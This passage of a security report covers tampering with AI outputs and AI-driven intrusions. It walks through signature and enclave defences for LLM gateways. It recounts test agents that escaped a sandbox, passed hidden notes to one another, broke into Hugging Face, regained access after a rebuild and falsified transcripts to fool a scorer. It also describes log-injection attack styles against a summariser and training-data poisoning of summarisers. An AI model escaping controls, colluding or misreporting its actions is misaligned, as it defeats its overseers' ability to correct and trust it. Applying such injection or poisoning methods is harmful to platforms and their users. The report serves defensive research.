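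where *i* identifies the session, *n* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request and *c* contains the tool calls. The function *κ* puts each into its standard form, and *H* computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the content does. Including *i* and *n* prevents the gateway from reusing an old response. Removing the signature does not help an attacker either, because the local program rejects unsigned responses.

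A valid signature proves that the tool calls came from the holder of the provider's key and that nobody changed them on the way. In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of the 694 unaltered ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to a typical wait of 17.8 seconds. The greater burden is organisational, since the provider has to run the signing server and protect its key.

The scheme does not sign ordinary prose, which is a serious gap for someone reading a summary. A gateway could still change "missed the target" to "met the target". Luo and colleagues left prose out because gateways often reformat it, and a signature over every character would reject legitimate responses. An optional layer encrypts the whole message between the local program and the signing server. Encryption of this type normally also exposes changes, but Luo and colleagues still list unsigned prose as a limitation.

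Altered requests are another gap. Fastowski and colleagues note that if a gateway changes only the question, the provider will return a false answer with a genuine signature. Tying the response to the request prevents this only if the signed record includes the user's actual words, and sign-c leaves out prose. A gateway can also refuse to forward messages, but the user would notice that.

A signature also does not show that the provider's own platform was uncompromised. If someone has altered the weights, poisoned a document store or changed the text before it reaches the signing server, the provider will sign the altered answer like any other.

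### Gateways in attested hardware

The alternative is to let the user check what the gateway's software does. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a gateway called AEGIS that handles plain text only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its administrator cannot read or change. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the program inside the enclave. AEGIS uses it in this way:

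1. The gateway's operator publishes the source code and records the release in a public log. The user, or the user's coding agent, inspects the code, builds the program from it and saves the resulting hash.
2. At the start of each session, a local program sends the enclave a new random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing that number, the hash of its program and a fingerprint of the certificate that secures the connection.
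3. The local program compares these values with the ones it expects. It sends the user's request only if they all match.
4. The operator's ordinary server chooses which provider account to use, but it can name a destination only from a list fixed inside the enclave.
5. The enclave forwards the request and the response without changing them. The operator receives token counts for billing and never sees the text.

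The random number shows that the attestation is new, and the certificate's fingerprint shows that it belongs to this connection. If the client checks the attestation only after sending a request, an unverified gateway has already read that request.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. The inspection in step 1 has to establish that, so AEGIS keeps the code that handles users' text to 851 lines. In a small trial, one coding agent found all ten faults that Xie and colleagues had planted in the code and another found eight, so automated inspection can miss faults.

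AEGIS blocked the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had defined, all of which worked against an ordinary gateway. Unlike sign-c, it protects prose as well as tool calls, in both requests and responses, and the provider does not have to change anything. It adds about 6 milliseconds per request. But the gateway's operator has to adopt it, and a dishonest operator has no reason to. AEGIS also lacks some of the functions that companies use gateways for, such as converting requests between providers' formats or keeping a record of conversations. Putting those functions inside the enclave would give users more code to inspect.

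The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, choose among the approved accounts and refuse service. The design's guarantees do not cover attacks that extract secrets from the enclave's hardware, or a dishonest or compromised provider. AEGIS checks that it has connected to the right company's server, then delivers whatever answer that server sends.

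## Malware directed by an AI model

People planned most of the attacks described so far and wrote the tools in advance. In 2026, attackers left more of that work to AI models. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, where many developers download models, although nobody had told them to. They controlled production machines, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

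### Four meanings of "AI malware"

*Code written with AI help* is ordinary malware whose author used a model as a programming assistant. The model has no role once the attack begins.

*Code that calls a model while running* acts on the model's replies during an attack. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first examples it had found, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Such programs have a model write malicious scripts on demand instead of carrying the scripts themselves. In February 2026 Google reported another example, HONESTCUE, which requests code from Google's Gemini model that downloads and runs a further program. Google described this kind of malware as experimental.

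In *an intrusion run by agents*, a model uses the result of each step to choose the next, working with whatever tools and passwords it has. The intrusion may have no fixed program at its centre. The security company Elastic lists JADEPUFFER, which extorts money from database owners, as an example.

*Ordinary malware aimed at AI servers*, such as the PoeLLM miner, does not use an AI model. It involves AI only because the machines it targets run AI software.

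AI-driven malware here means only code that calls a model and intrusions run by agents, because in both, a model chooses actions or writes code during the attack. Promptware is similar, but the attacker supplies only text, and the victim's own model carries out the attack.

### What investigators have found in use

Malware that involves AI is rare on victims' computers. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) analysed 405 samples for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They ranged from programs that only borrowed the name of an AI product to ones that worked in agent-like loops. Only 12 had appeared on the custom
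 computers that the company monitors. The rest, about 97%, existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal, a site to which people upload suspicious files. Most were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions. Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample bound for a customer. McBroom concludes that AI changes how attackers write malware but not how it runs.

That conclusion best fits code written with AI help. A count of samples is also likely to miss intrusions run by agents, because an agent that runs commands with a stolen password may leave no file to upload. Evidence on those intrusions comes mainly from incident investigators and the companies whose models the attackers used.

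Google's September 2026 threat report describes one such case. According to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker used several cooperating agents and took less than six hours to build and launch a large credential-theft operation. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers of every kind now benefit from AI.

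Anthropic published similar cases that month. A suspected member of ShinyHunters, a group known for mass data theft, took about 34 hours to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations. Agents built on Claude did almost all the work, according to IT Masters Mag's *Hackers usan AI Claude para ciberataques*. In another incident, the attacker started with one stolen developer token and gained full administrative control in under three hours.

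The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* describes a third case from Anthropic's report, in which hackers attacked more than 20 organisations. Anthropic identified the hackers with Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States and Britain link to Russian foreign intelligence. The hackers' agents monitored whether security tools detected the group's malware, and whenever a tool did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware.

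This is compatible with McBroom's finding that existing tools catch AI-enabled malware, because rebuilding a program mainly helps it evade tools that identify it by its code, and helps less against tools that monitor its behaviour. Still, a count of known samples cannot include versions that nobody has recognised yet. The published cases do not give a rate either, since they are the ones that Google and Anthropic caught and chose to describe.

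### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The July intrusion began as an OpenAI test using ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI reduced the safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and could fetch software packages only through an internal server called Artifactory.

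Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave notes for one another on Artifactory. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack.

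From 8 July, agents got past the network controls by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They then took over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as a base. An OpenAI research prototype never meant for release carried out most of the attack, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out the rest.

On 10 July an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's processing machines disclose secrets when they opened it. A related method let the agents run commands on those machines, and they eventually ran code on 41 production machines. On each machine a small program checked every five seconds for new instructions, which the agents left in a public dataset on Hugging Face.

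Within 13 hours, the agents went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several server clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories. In one repository, they proposed a change and used it to trigger an automated job, but nobody merged or deployed the change.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. By the last day, 13 July, the agents were copying out data, securing their access and removing traces.

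The investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' goal. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. On either account, changing what Hugging Face's users received would not have helped the agents.

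### Detection and clean-up

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through a combination of alerts in its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

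Elastic lists signs that exposed the agents, including retries of steps that had already succeeded, skilled moves followed by malformed commands, and searches that named the test. The agents also left encryption keys behind.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about Artifactory on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials, which it had already replaced.

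OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to intervene. An alert on 27 June led its staff to agents that were misusing Artifactory, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message repositories and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. It eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment and stopped all use of the prototype.

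### What the agents altered

On 16 July Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also said it had verified its published software packages and container images were clean. In its timeline of 27 July, the company said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets connected with the tests, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

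The agents stored orders and stolen data in public parts of the site. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories that held 544 such objects, so Hugging Face's finding presumably concerns content that other people had published.

The agents could probably have altered models as well. The 14 credentials gave write access, which normally lets someone replace the files in a repository, including a model's weights. Anyone who later downloaded that model would have run the altered version. The agents met two of the three conditions for a persistent output compromise, because they controlled Hugging Face's systems and kept that control beyond a single session. There is no sign that they met the third, an effect on anyone's answers.

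The agents came closer to tampering inside OpenAI. On 9 July, one agent tricked Artifactory into storing the agent's package under the name of a trusted one, so a later request for the trusted package could have delivered the agent's version instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had run the package. The aim was to pass the test. No OpenAI customers were affected.

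### Old methods at a new pace

AI may have made little difference to how the agents got in. In *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, Akamai breaks the intrusion into seven steps, including collecting credentials from a machine and using a stolen key to join an internal network. Akamai thinks none of them would have surprised a security tester in 2015. Elastic's existing detection rules cover several of these steps. Attacks on LLM servers fit this view too, since PoeLLM's operators probably exploited a LiteLLM flaw that already had a fix.

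The objection is strong as advice to defenders. Hugging Face would have been safer if its processing machines had stored fewer secrets and if a single stolen credential had given access to fewer systems. OpenAI itself writes that groups of attacking agents do not change the basic rules of intrusion.

The argument is weaker as a claim about what AI can do. The agents discovered several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so applying every available update would not have contained them. Familiar steps also become more dangerous when hundreds of agents can try variations day and night. One incident cannot establish whether known flaws and ordinary methods explain most intrusions, and McBroom's figures cover malware samples rather than intrusions. The companies that make the argument also sell conventional defences, although the OpenAI report supports much of what they say.

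Because the conditions were unusual, this case may overstate the risk. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, and it later found that adding its production instructions and software could make such behaviour more than 100 times less likely. However, criminals can choose models without safeguards, and the groups in Anthropic's report made substantial progress with a commercial model.

### What a model adds to persistence

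A conventional foothold does only what its author programmed it to do, so if a defender deletes it, a person has to notice and find another way in. An AI model directing the malware can do both itself, and this kind of adaptation after losing access has happened at least once in a real system.

In late June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, created their own accounts and installed add-ons that ran their commands. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, brought up a rebuilt one early the next day and blocked the route the agents had used. Agents were back on the internet within two days, and a week after the rebuild they had found another flaw and regained administrator control.

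These were mostly new agents in new tests, so no foothold had survived in the usual sense. But OpenAI had trained the prototype while agents were passing notes through Artifactory, and the training had rewarded similar improvised communication. The company thinks this probably made the idea more likely to recur. If so, part of what survived was in the model, where a clean copy of the server could not remove it.

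Agents could also reuse one another's work. On 19 July a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to create a new administrator login. OpenAI notes that an attacker who can keep creating logins does not need to leave a program running. Judged by the events a compromise can survive, this attacker would seem to fail at the first rebuild, yet the operator would still have an intruder a few days later. Midnight Blizzard's agents adapted differently, by rebuilding malware that security tools had begun to recognise.

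Working at scale is the best-documented advantage. The 700 agents at Hugging Face and the 2,100 sets of tokens taken by the suspected ShinyHunters member were both observed in real intrusions. Scale helps persistence because an attacker can maintain footholds in many places at once, and defenders have to find all of them. However, thousands of actions also give defenders more to detect.

*Editing text to suit its context* was demonstrated in both Feldman and colleagues' email test and Luo and colleagues' gateway. No investigator has reported an intruding model doing this to the answers a live service gives its users, so that use remains an inference.

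The closest observed case involves records rather than answers. Some agents in the ExploitGym test tried to make their own transcripts misleading because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. The agents made it appear that they had run a different command from the one they ran. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. In both accounts, agents tried to mislead a particular reader, although that reader was an automatic scorer and the agents were hiding their own actions.

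### A coding assistant's settings as a foothold

An attacker can also use an AI tool simply to launch malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a case in which an attacker changed a coding assistant's settings file so that opening the assistant downloaded a backdoor. If the developer deleted only the backdoor, the altered file could download it again the next time they opened the assistant.

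Settings files suit this purpose unusually well. The security company Tenable notes that developers trust them as configuration, the programming software acts on them automatically, and the model treats their contents as authoritative instructions. According to Google, scanners that look for known malicious patterns often find nothing because the files are correctly written and look legitimate. A setting that launches a program is also more reliable than the text that the TrapDoor campaign planted in project files, because it does not require the model to follow an instruction.

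Reinstalling the assistant may not help either. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Google's coding tool Antigravity that let a malicious project install a backdoor, which remained even after a user completely removed and reinstalled the program. Researchers found the flaw, and the entry is not evidence that criminals used it.

In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the extension for Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. It appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace that supplies several code editors. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that it was available to users of the editor Cursor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to give the attacker a remote login, set itself to start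 again after a reboot, and sent back the names, but not the values, of stored passwords and keys.

Neither the settings file nor the extension needed a model to make decisions, so both are ordinary malware that uses an AI tool for persistence. They matter for output integrity because an intruder who can edit an assistant's settings may also be able to edit its standing instructions, and code inside the extension is close to the text that passes between developer and model. The malicious extension's reported functions were remote access and reconnaissance, neither of which changed Claude's answers.

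### Could AI-driven malware rewrite a platform's answers?

Malware directed by an AI model would combine these dangers if it persisted in an LLM platform and changed selected answers. It would need six abilities to do this, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Ability | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Break into an AI platform | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Happened |
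| Keep access or regain it | Agents' return to the rebuilt Artifactory server | Happened in a research environment |
| Reach a part that shapes answers | Malware in the LiteLLM gateway | Happened, but with ordinary malware |
| Run a model from inside the victim's systems | An intruder's AI workloads in a victim's cloud | Happened, for another purpose |
| Rewrite chosen answers convincingly | Luo and colleagues' gateway | Shown in a laboratory |
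| Do so for a long time without anyone noticing | No direct evidence | Inferred |

Google's September report describes an intruder who ran AI workloads in a victim's cloud. According to SecurityBrief, the attacker entered a company's cloud with an exposed access token, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware. On an LLM platform, the intruder could go further and use the victim's own model to do the rewriting, and requests to a model would hardly stand out. Even on developers' machines, Elastic recommends treating connections to model providers as background information rather than as evidence of an attack by themselves.

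Being selective would keep the cost low. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service gives 100,000 answers a day and the attacker cares about one company, which comes up in 0.1% of them. A simple keyword filter could pick those out, leaving the model to rewrite

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

answers a day. A busy service would probably not notice the extra computing, and the other 99,900 answers would look normal in any routine test of quality.

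None of the intrusions described here combines all six abilities. In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke in, kept control and probably had write access to models, but they did not target users' answers and left thousands of traces. Midnight Blizzard broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected guests' internet traffic through its own servers. Microsoft found that hackers linked to the group had used such access to pass off malware as software updates, and that AI had helped with much of the operation. This case combined AI-assisted intrusion with altered content, but the content was a fake update rather than a model's answer.

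Google's reports offer a little more evidence that the combination was absent, at least early in the year. In February, Google (2026) wrote that it had not observed advanced persistent threat groups (well-resourced hackers who stay in a victim's systems for long periods) directly attacking leading models or generative AI products. That statement predates the summer's events and covers only what Google could see.

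An attacker can also change answers in simpler ways, such as editing a system prompt, as someone did with Grok's, or planting a false sentence in a document store. The platform's own model then writes the altered text, so the attacker does not need to supply another model. Using a model to direct the malware would be worth the effort mainly for an attacker who wants to decide case by case which answers to change and expects the operator to keep trying to remove the tampering.

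## How altered summaries change decisions

An attacker who can rewrite answers gains little until someone acts on one. Sometimes the answer states what to do, as in Eclypsium's test, where a user with chest pain received advice from the tampered model to stay at home. More often, a person reads a summary, weighs it against what they already believe and decides. The harm from an altered summary depends on how close that decision was and on whether anyone opens the source.

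### Four ways to change a summary

Take an invented incident report from a company's security team:

*At 02:10 on Tuesday an intruder entered the payroll server with a contractor's stolen password and copied 4,000 staff records. We disabled the account at 06:30. Backups are intact. We have not ruled out access to the payment system.*

A manager has to decide whether to shut down a payment system and asks an assistant for a short summary. An attacker can alter the summary by omitting facts, softening them, replacing them or shifting the emphasis.

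| Change | What happens to the content | What the manager reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | The main facts remain | An intruder copied 4,000 staff records from the payroll server and may have reached the payment system. |
| Omission | An important fact disappears | An intruder copied 4,000 staff records from the payroll server. |
| Softening | The facts remain, in weaker words | An irregular login affected some payroll data, and checks on the payment system are continuing. |
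| Substitution of facts | A false detail replaces a true one | An intruder copied 40 staff records from the payroll server and may have reached the payment system. |
| Shifted emphasis | The facts remain, but reassuring ones come first | Backups are intact and the team has disabled a compromised account. An intruder had copied 4,000 staff records and may have reached the payment system. |

A careful reader has some chance of catching three of these changes. A colleague may mention something that contradicts the false figure of 40. Vague wording such as "some payroll data" can prompt the reader to ask how much. When only the emphasis has shifted, the summary still contains every fact.

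A reader who sees only the summary cannot detect an omission. If a second company's report were identical except that its team had ruled out access to the payment system, an honest summary of it could match the omission example in the table word for word. The manager will probably also assume the payment system is safe, because a competent assistant would have mentioned a threat to it. Even if someone finds the omission, it has an innocent explanation, because every summary leaves things out.

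### An altered email

In an early demonstration from 2024, Feldman, Dant and Foulds had GPT-4 make several of these changes to one email. The email came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and in it a prospective buyer asked for documents about a power plant. GPT-4 changed the plant's name from Lincoln to Washington, moved an emissions test from May to June, altered the testing firm's name, and turned a July breakdown at unit 7 into an August breakdown at unit 8. It also weakened the wording slightly by changing memos "indicating" a breakdown to memos "suggesting" one.

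GPT-4 also added requests for five years of safety records and three years of energy data, which would have given the recipients extra work. Feldman and colleagues did not measure how readers reacted to the altered email.

### Attack logs that hide the attack

Some security analysts now use an LLM to summarise logs, the automatic records of requests and logins. Outsiders write much of what a log contains. If an intruder types a sentence into a login box, the log stores it, and the model later reads it alongside the evidence of the intrusion. An attacker can therefore send instructions to the model without a password, and the text stays available for as long as the organisation keeps its logs.

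Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each condition, of which 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to log in with stolen passwords. To each of the 120 they added text addressed to the model, in one of four styles:

- a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions;
- a false claim of authority, as if a security manager had approved the entry;
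- imitated formatting, which seemed to end the log entry and supply a verdict;
- an order that looked like encoded data.

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tested every combination of style and task at four levels of defence, making 48 conditions. At the lowest level, the model received the log text unprotected. The next level put tags around each field and instructed the model to treat the contents as untrusted. The other two levels kept the tags; one added a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the other added a fixed set of permitted answers.

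They used two measures. One counts the answers that explicitly label an attack as benign. The other, the injection success rate, also counts summaries that leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needs to act. The two styles that worked best on summaries gave these results:

| Defence | Imitated formatting: explicit label | Imitated formatting: any success | False authority: explicit label | False authority: any success |
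|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96% | 7% | 49% |
| Tags and a warning | 0% | 75% | 3% | 44% |
| Tags and a filter | 0% | 27% | 20% | 35% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 0% | 38% | 0% | 24% |

When the inserted text used imitated formatting and there was no defence, none of the summaries carried the false label, but 96% omitted or softened the attack or advised no action. The inserted text must have caused this, because when the order was disguised as encoded data, it altered no summaries and the model reported the attacks.

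A monitor that searches for the label "benign" works when the model assigns labels, because a wrong answer must contain the wrong label. A summary can mislead by leaving words out, which the search cannot detect. In the worst condition, such a monitor would have missed all of the roughly 115 altered summaries. When the attack used false claims of authority and no defence was in place, it would have caught about one in seven.

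In one of Pandey and Bhujang's examples of a successful attack with imitated formatting, the summary states that the entry "has been classified as benign". Their count of explicit labels evidently did not include sentences like that, so a monitor that searched for "benign" anywhere in the text would do somewhat better than the zeros in the table imply. It would still miss summaries that left the attack out.

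Averaged over all tasks and styles, the attack success rate fell from 27% with no defence to 12% with fixed answers. This average overstates how well the defences work, because it includes two styles that almost never succeeded, and an attacker would pick the most effective one. For summaries, the most effective style still succeeded 38% of the time against fixed answers. Limiting the model to approved sentences roughly halved the success rate of both styles in the table, compared with using only tags and a warning. It could not stop them entirely, because the inserted text could still affect how the model interpreted the log and therefore which sentence it chose.

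These rates may not apply to current systems, because Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, now old model on invented logs. Their results also show how quickly such figures date. A simulation based on earlier research predicted that blunt orders would work 92% of the time when the task was labelling, but in the real test they never worked. The monitor's weakness is more durable because it does not depend on which model wrote the summary.

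### Summarisers with poisoned training

The attacker in those tests has to insert text into every log entry. Poisoned training data can instead make a model distort summaries of ordinary documents, with no trigger phrase and no further action by the attacker. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, did this by choosing the training examples with the greatest influence on the model and rewriting their summaries to reverse the tone or add abusive language.

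Two years later, in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) added two subtler goals: replacing a name, date or number with a false one, and skewing how summaries portrayed demographic groups. They tested all four goals on nine models and six document collections, mostly with 5% to 20% of the training examples poisoned.

Standard quality tests barely detect such changes. The usual score, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so if an attacker changes one number in a 50-word summary, the other 49 words still match.

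Poisoning also had the side effect of making the models copy more from the source, which is easier to measure. Thota and Nilizadeh compared each sentence of a summary with the most similar sentence in the source, on a scale where higher values mean closer copying. Clean models scored between 0.59 and 0.71, and poisoned ones between 0.77 and 0.90. This copying may itself mislead readers, because a summary full of the source's own phrases looks faithful even if the model copied the wrong sentences.

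Their defence for operators who still have the training data works in three steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each training example affects the model, and keep the top fifth.
2. Flag the examples in that group whose summaries have the wrong tone, contain abuse, contradict the source or portray groups unevenly.
3. Train the model in reverse on the flagged examples.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on an example. The third step increases it:

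θ_new = θ + α ∇L(θ)

Here *L* is the error on the flagged examples, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, and *α* is a small step size. With 10% of the data poisoned, reverse training took 14 minutes and removed the unwanted behaviour in about 85% of cases. Deleting the flagged examples and retraining from scratch took 18 minutes and removed all of it. Reverse training is therefore hard to recommend for small models, but it makes more sense for large ones, where retraining takes several hours.

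An attacker who knows about the defence can spread the poison over less influential examples, which lowered the share that Thota and Nilizadeh found from 90% to 74%. The four checks in the second step also don't test for missing facts. A training summary that left out one unfavourable fact could have the right tone and contain only true statements, so it would probably pass all four.

Operators who have only the finished model can use a second test. It makes small changes to a document's opening sentences, such as typing errors or synonyms, and measures how much more often the model then leaves those sentences out. Clean models scored 3.0 on average and poisoned ones at least 8.1, so a cut-off of 7.5 separated them without false alarms. But the lowest poisoned score was only 0.6 above the cut-off, and the models were all poisoned for one or more of the same four goals.

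### How softening reverses a decision

Suppose the manager in the invented example starts with a 10% probability that the intruder has reached the payment system, which is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence changes the odds according to its likelihood ratio, the number of times more likely that evidence would be if the intruder had got in than if not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The full incident report has a ratio of 9. The new odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even, and the probability is 50%. The softened summary sounds like something a security team might write after any minor incident, so its ratio is only 2. The odds are then 1/9 × 2 = 2/9, and the probability is

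2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

Shutting down the system costs $30,000 and would prevent a $100,000 theft if the intruder is there, so a shutdown is worthwhile when the probability that the intruder is there exceeds 30%. A manager who reads the report shuts the system down, but one who reads only the summary leaves it running. At the true probability of 50%, leaving it running has an expected loss of $50,000, so the softened wording costs the company an expected $20,000, even though the summary contains no false statement.

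The attacker does not have to push the ratio all the way down to 2. The 30% threshold corresponds to odds of 3/7, so the break-even ratio is

(3/7) / (1/9) ≈ 3.9

and anything below that reverses the decision. Much stronger evidence is harder to defeat. With a ratio of 100, the probability would be 92%, and softening by the same factor of 4.5 would reduce it only to 71%, still well above the threshold. Softening is most useful to an attacker when the honest evidence justifies action by a modest margin, as it often does early in an investigation.

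### When another program reads the summary

Now suppose a second program compiles a weekly report for the company's directors. It reads the incident summaries, estimates each risk and lists those above 30%. Because the first summary softened the payroll incident, the program puts the risk at 18% and leaves the incident out, so the directors do not know to ask about it.

The second program worked correctly, and nobody tampered with it. An auditor who compared the weekly report with the summaries would find that they agree. A more capable model would not help if it received only the summary, because the missing evidence is in the incident report, which the program never opens.

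The error can also grow through repetition. Suppose a false summary supports an alarming conclusion with a ratio of 9, and a second program repeats the conclusion in its own words. A reader who treats the two texts as independent sources multiplies the ratios. From the same 10% starting point, the odds become 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, a probability of 90%, although the second text added no evidence.

Wording can sway models, as it does people. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the safe option described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. They chose the safe option more often when they read about lives saved. When they could open cards with background information, the gap between the two wordings fell to 10 percentage points or less in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models kept gaps of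 28 to 66 points. Newer systems may be less vulnerable, since reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of wording in work by Ge and colleagues that the paper cites.

### Do people choose differently?

Models change the tone of what they summarise even when nobody is attacking them. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews, then used another model to classify each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's tone differed from the source's in about 22% of cases. Most of these shifts were to or from neutral, and complete reversals did not exceed 4% in any test. About 6% of the summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of the source. The models were old or small, so current ones may do better.

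The distortion may also be greatest where it does the most harm. *Soft Deception by Design*, a field study of AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that the summaries were more favourable than the reviews. The inflation was up to twice the average for low-quality hotels.

The same UC San Diego group then tested the effect on readers. According to the university's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. The difference is large, but nobody spent any money. The researchers also chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, so the result is better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve than of what ordinary summaries do.

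A larger experiment found smaller effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable and those that stressed harms made them less favourable, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average person who read about harms ended up less favourable than about 61% of those who saw no summary.

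Summaries about harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported. After summaries about benefits, these changes were too small to rule out chance. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle strengthened only its effect on attitudes. In several comparisons, people who trusted AI more were easier to sway.

Comparing people who read a summary with people who read none probably understates the effect an attacker could have. An attacker could replace a summary about benefits with one about harms, and in Xu and colleagues' data, the opinions of people who read those two kinds of summary differed by about half a standard deviation. However, the experiment measured opinions immediately after reading, not later behavior.

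There is much less evidence on how often people open the source. *Soft Deception by Design* cites a 2025 survey by the polling company Morning Consult in which 58% of consumers said they read AI search summaries, but this does not show that they relied on the summaries alone. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, students faced the same choices as the models. Those who opened no more than one information card showed a 19-point gap between the two wordings, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. This difference may reflect the students or the topics rather than a protective effect of checking, because the students decided for themselves how many cards to open and each topic appeared in only one wording.

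A summary from a compromised model would look no different in style from a sound one, so its style is also unlikely to prompt readers to check it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people could not reliably tell whether a person or a model had written a research abstract unless someone told them.

### The ship that US forces nearly boarded

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a false report, based on unchecked AI output, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Scripps News, which carried a later CNN story, presents the case with no suggestion of tampering. The case is evidence of how much people rely on AI output, not of an attack.

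According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an intelligence report, which went out to military officials. The reformatting added no evidence, but it made the chatbot's mistake look like finished intelligence.

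Officials called off the boarding after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the material, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report.

A single case is not enough to estimate how often such errors get through, and this one became known because somebody caught it. But the sources suggest that the conditions were not unusual. Several told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and officials said the government had no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

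False alarms like this one are also the errors people are most likely to catch, because the preparations they set off give others a reason to look again. If the chatbot had missed a real cargo of nuclear components, no boarding party would have assembled, and probably nobody would have rechecked the manifest.

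## How security taxonomies classify these attacks

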